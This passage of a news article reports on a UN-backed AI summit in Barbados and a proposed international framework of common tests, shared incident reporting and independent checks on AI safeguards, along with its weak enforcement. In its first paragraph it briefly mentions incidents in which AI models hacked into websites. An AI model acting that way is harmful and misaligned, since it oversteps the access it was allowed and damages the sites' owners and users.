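Amandeep Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He attributed part of the concern about AI to incidents in which models had hacked into websites. Gill said the UN held the summit in Barbados partly because countries exposed to global risks should help shape the response.

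The framework Gill described would include common terms, comparable tests, shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and independent checks on safeguards. It would not be a treaty or a single set of rules for every country. Countries could deal with the remaining risks through insurance or greater resilience. The framework would draw on each of the competing views and be especially useful to governments that can't test frontier models themselves. For example, a health ministry could compare two foreign AI assistants if their developers had run the same tests.

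Governments would also need people who can test AI in local conditions. Guterres said a UN-supported network for building this capacity now has 27 centres in five regions and that he had proposed a global fund, WAM reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Smith's two claims are compatible if the AI that spreads is the kind that clinics and schools can test, rather than the newest frontier model.

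The main weakness of the proposal is enforcement. Independent oversight requires access to models, and nothing in the call obliges developers to provide it. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. As a stronger incentive, he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. Such a condition could work for the European Union, but small countries such as Barbados have too few customers to impose it alone and would have to act together.

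Governments can take up the proposal at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, at an AI summit in Switzerland in June or at the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.
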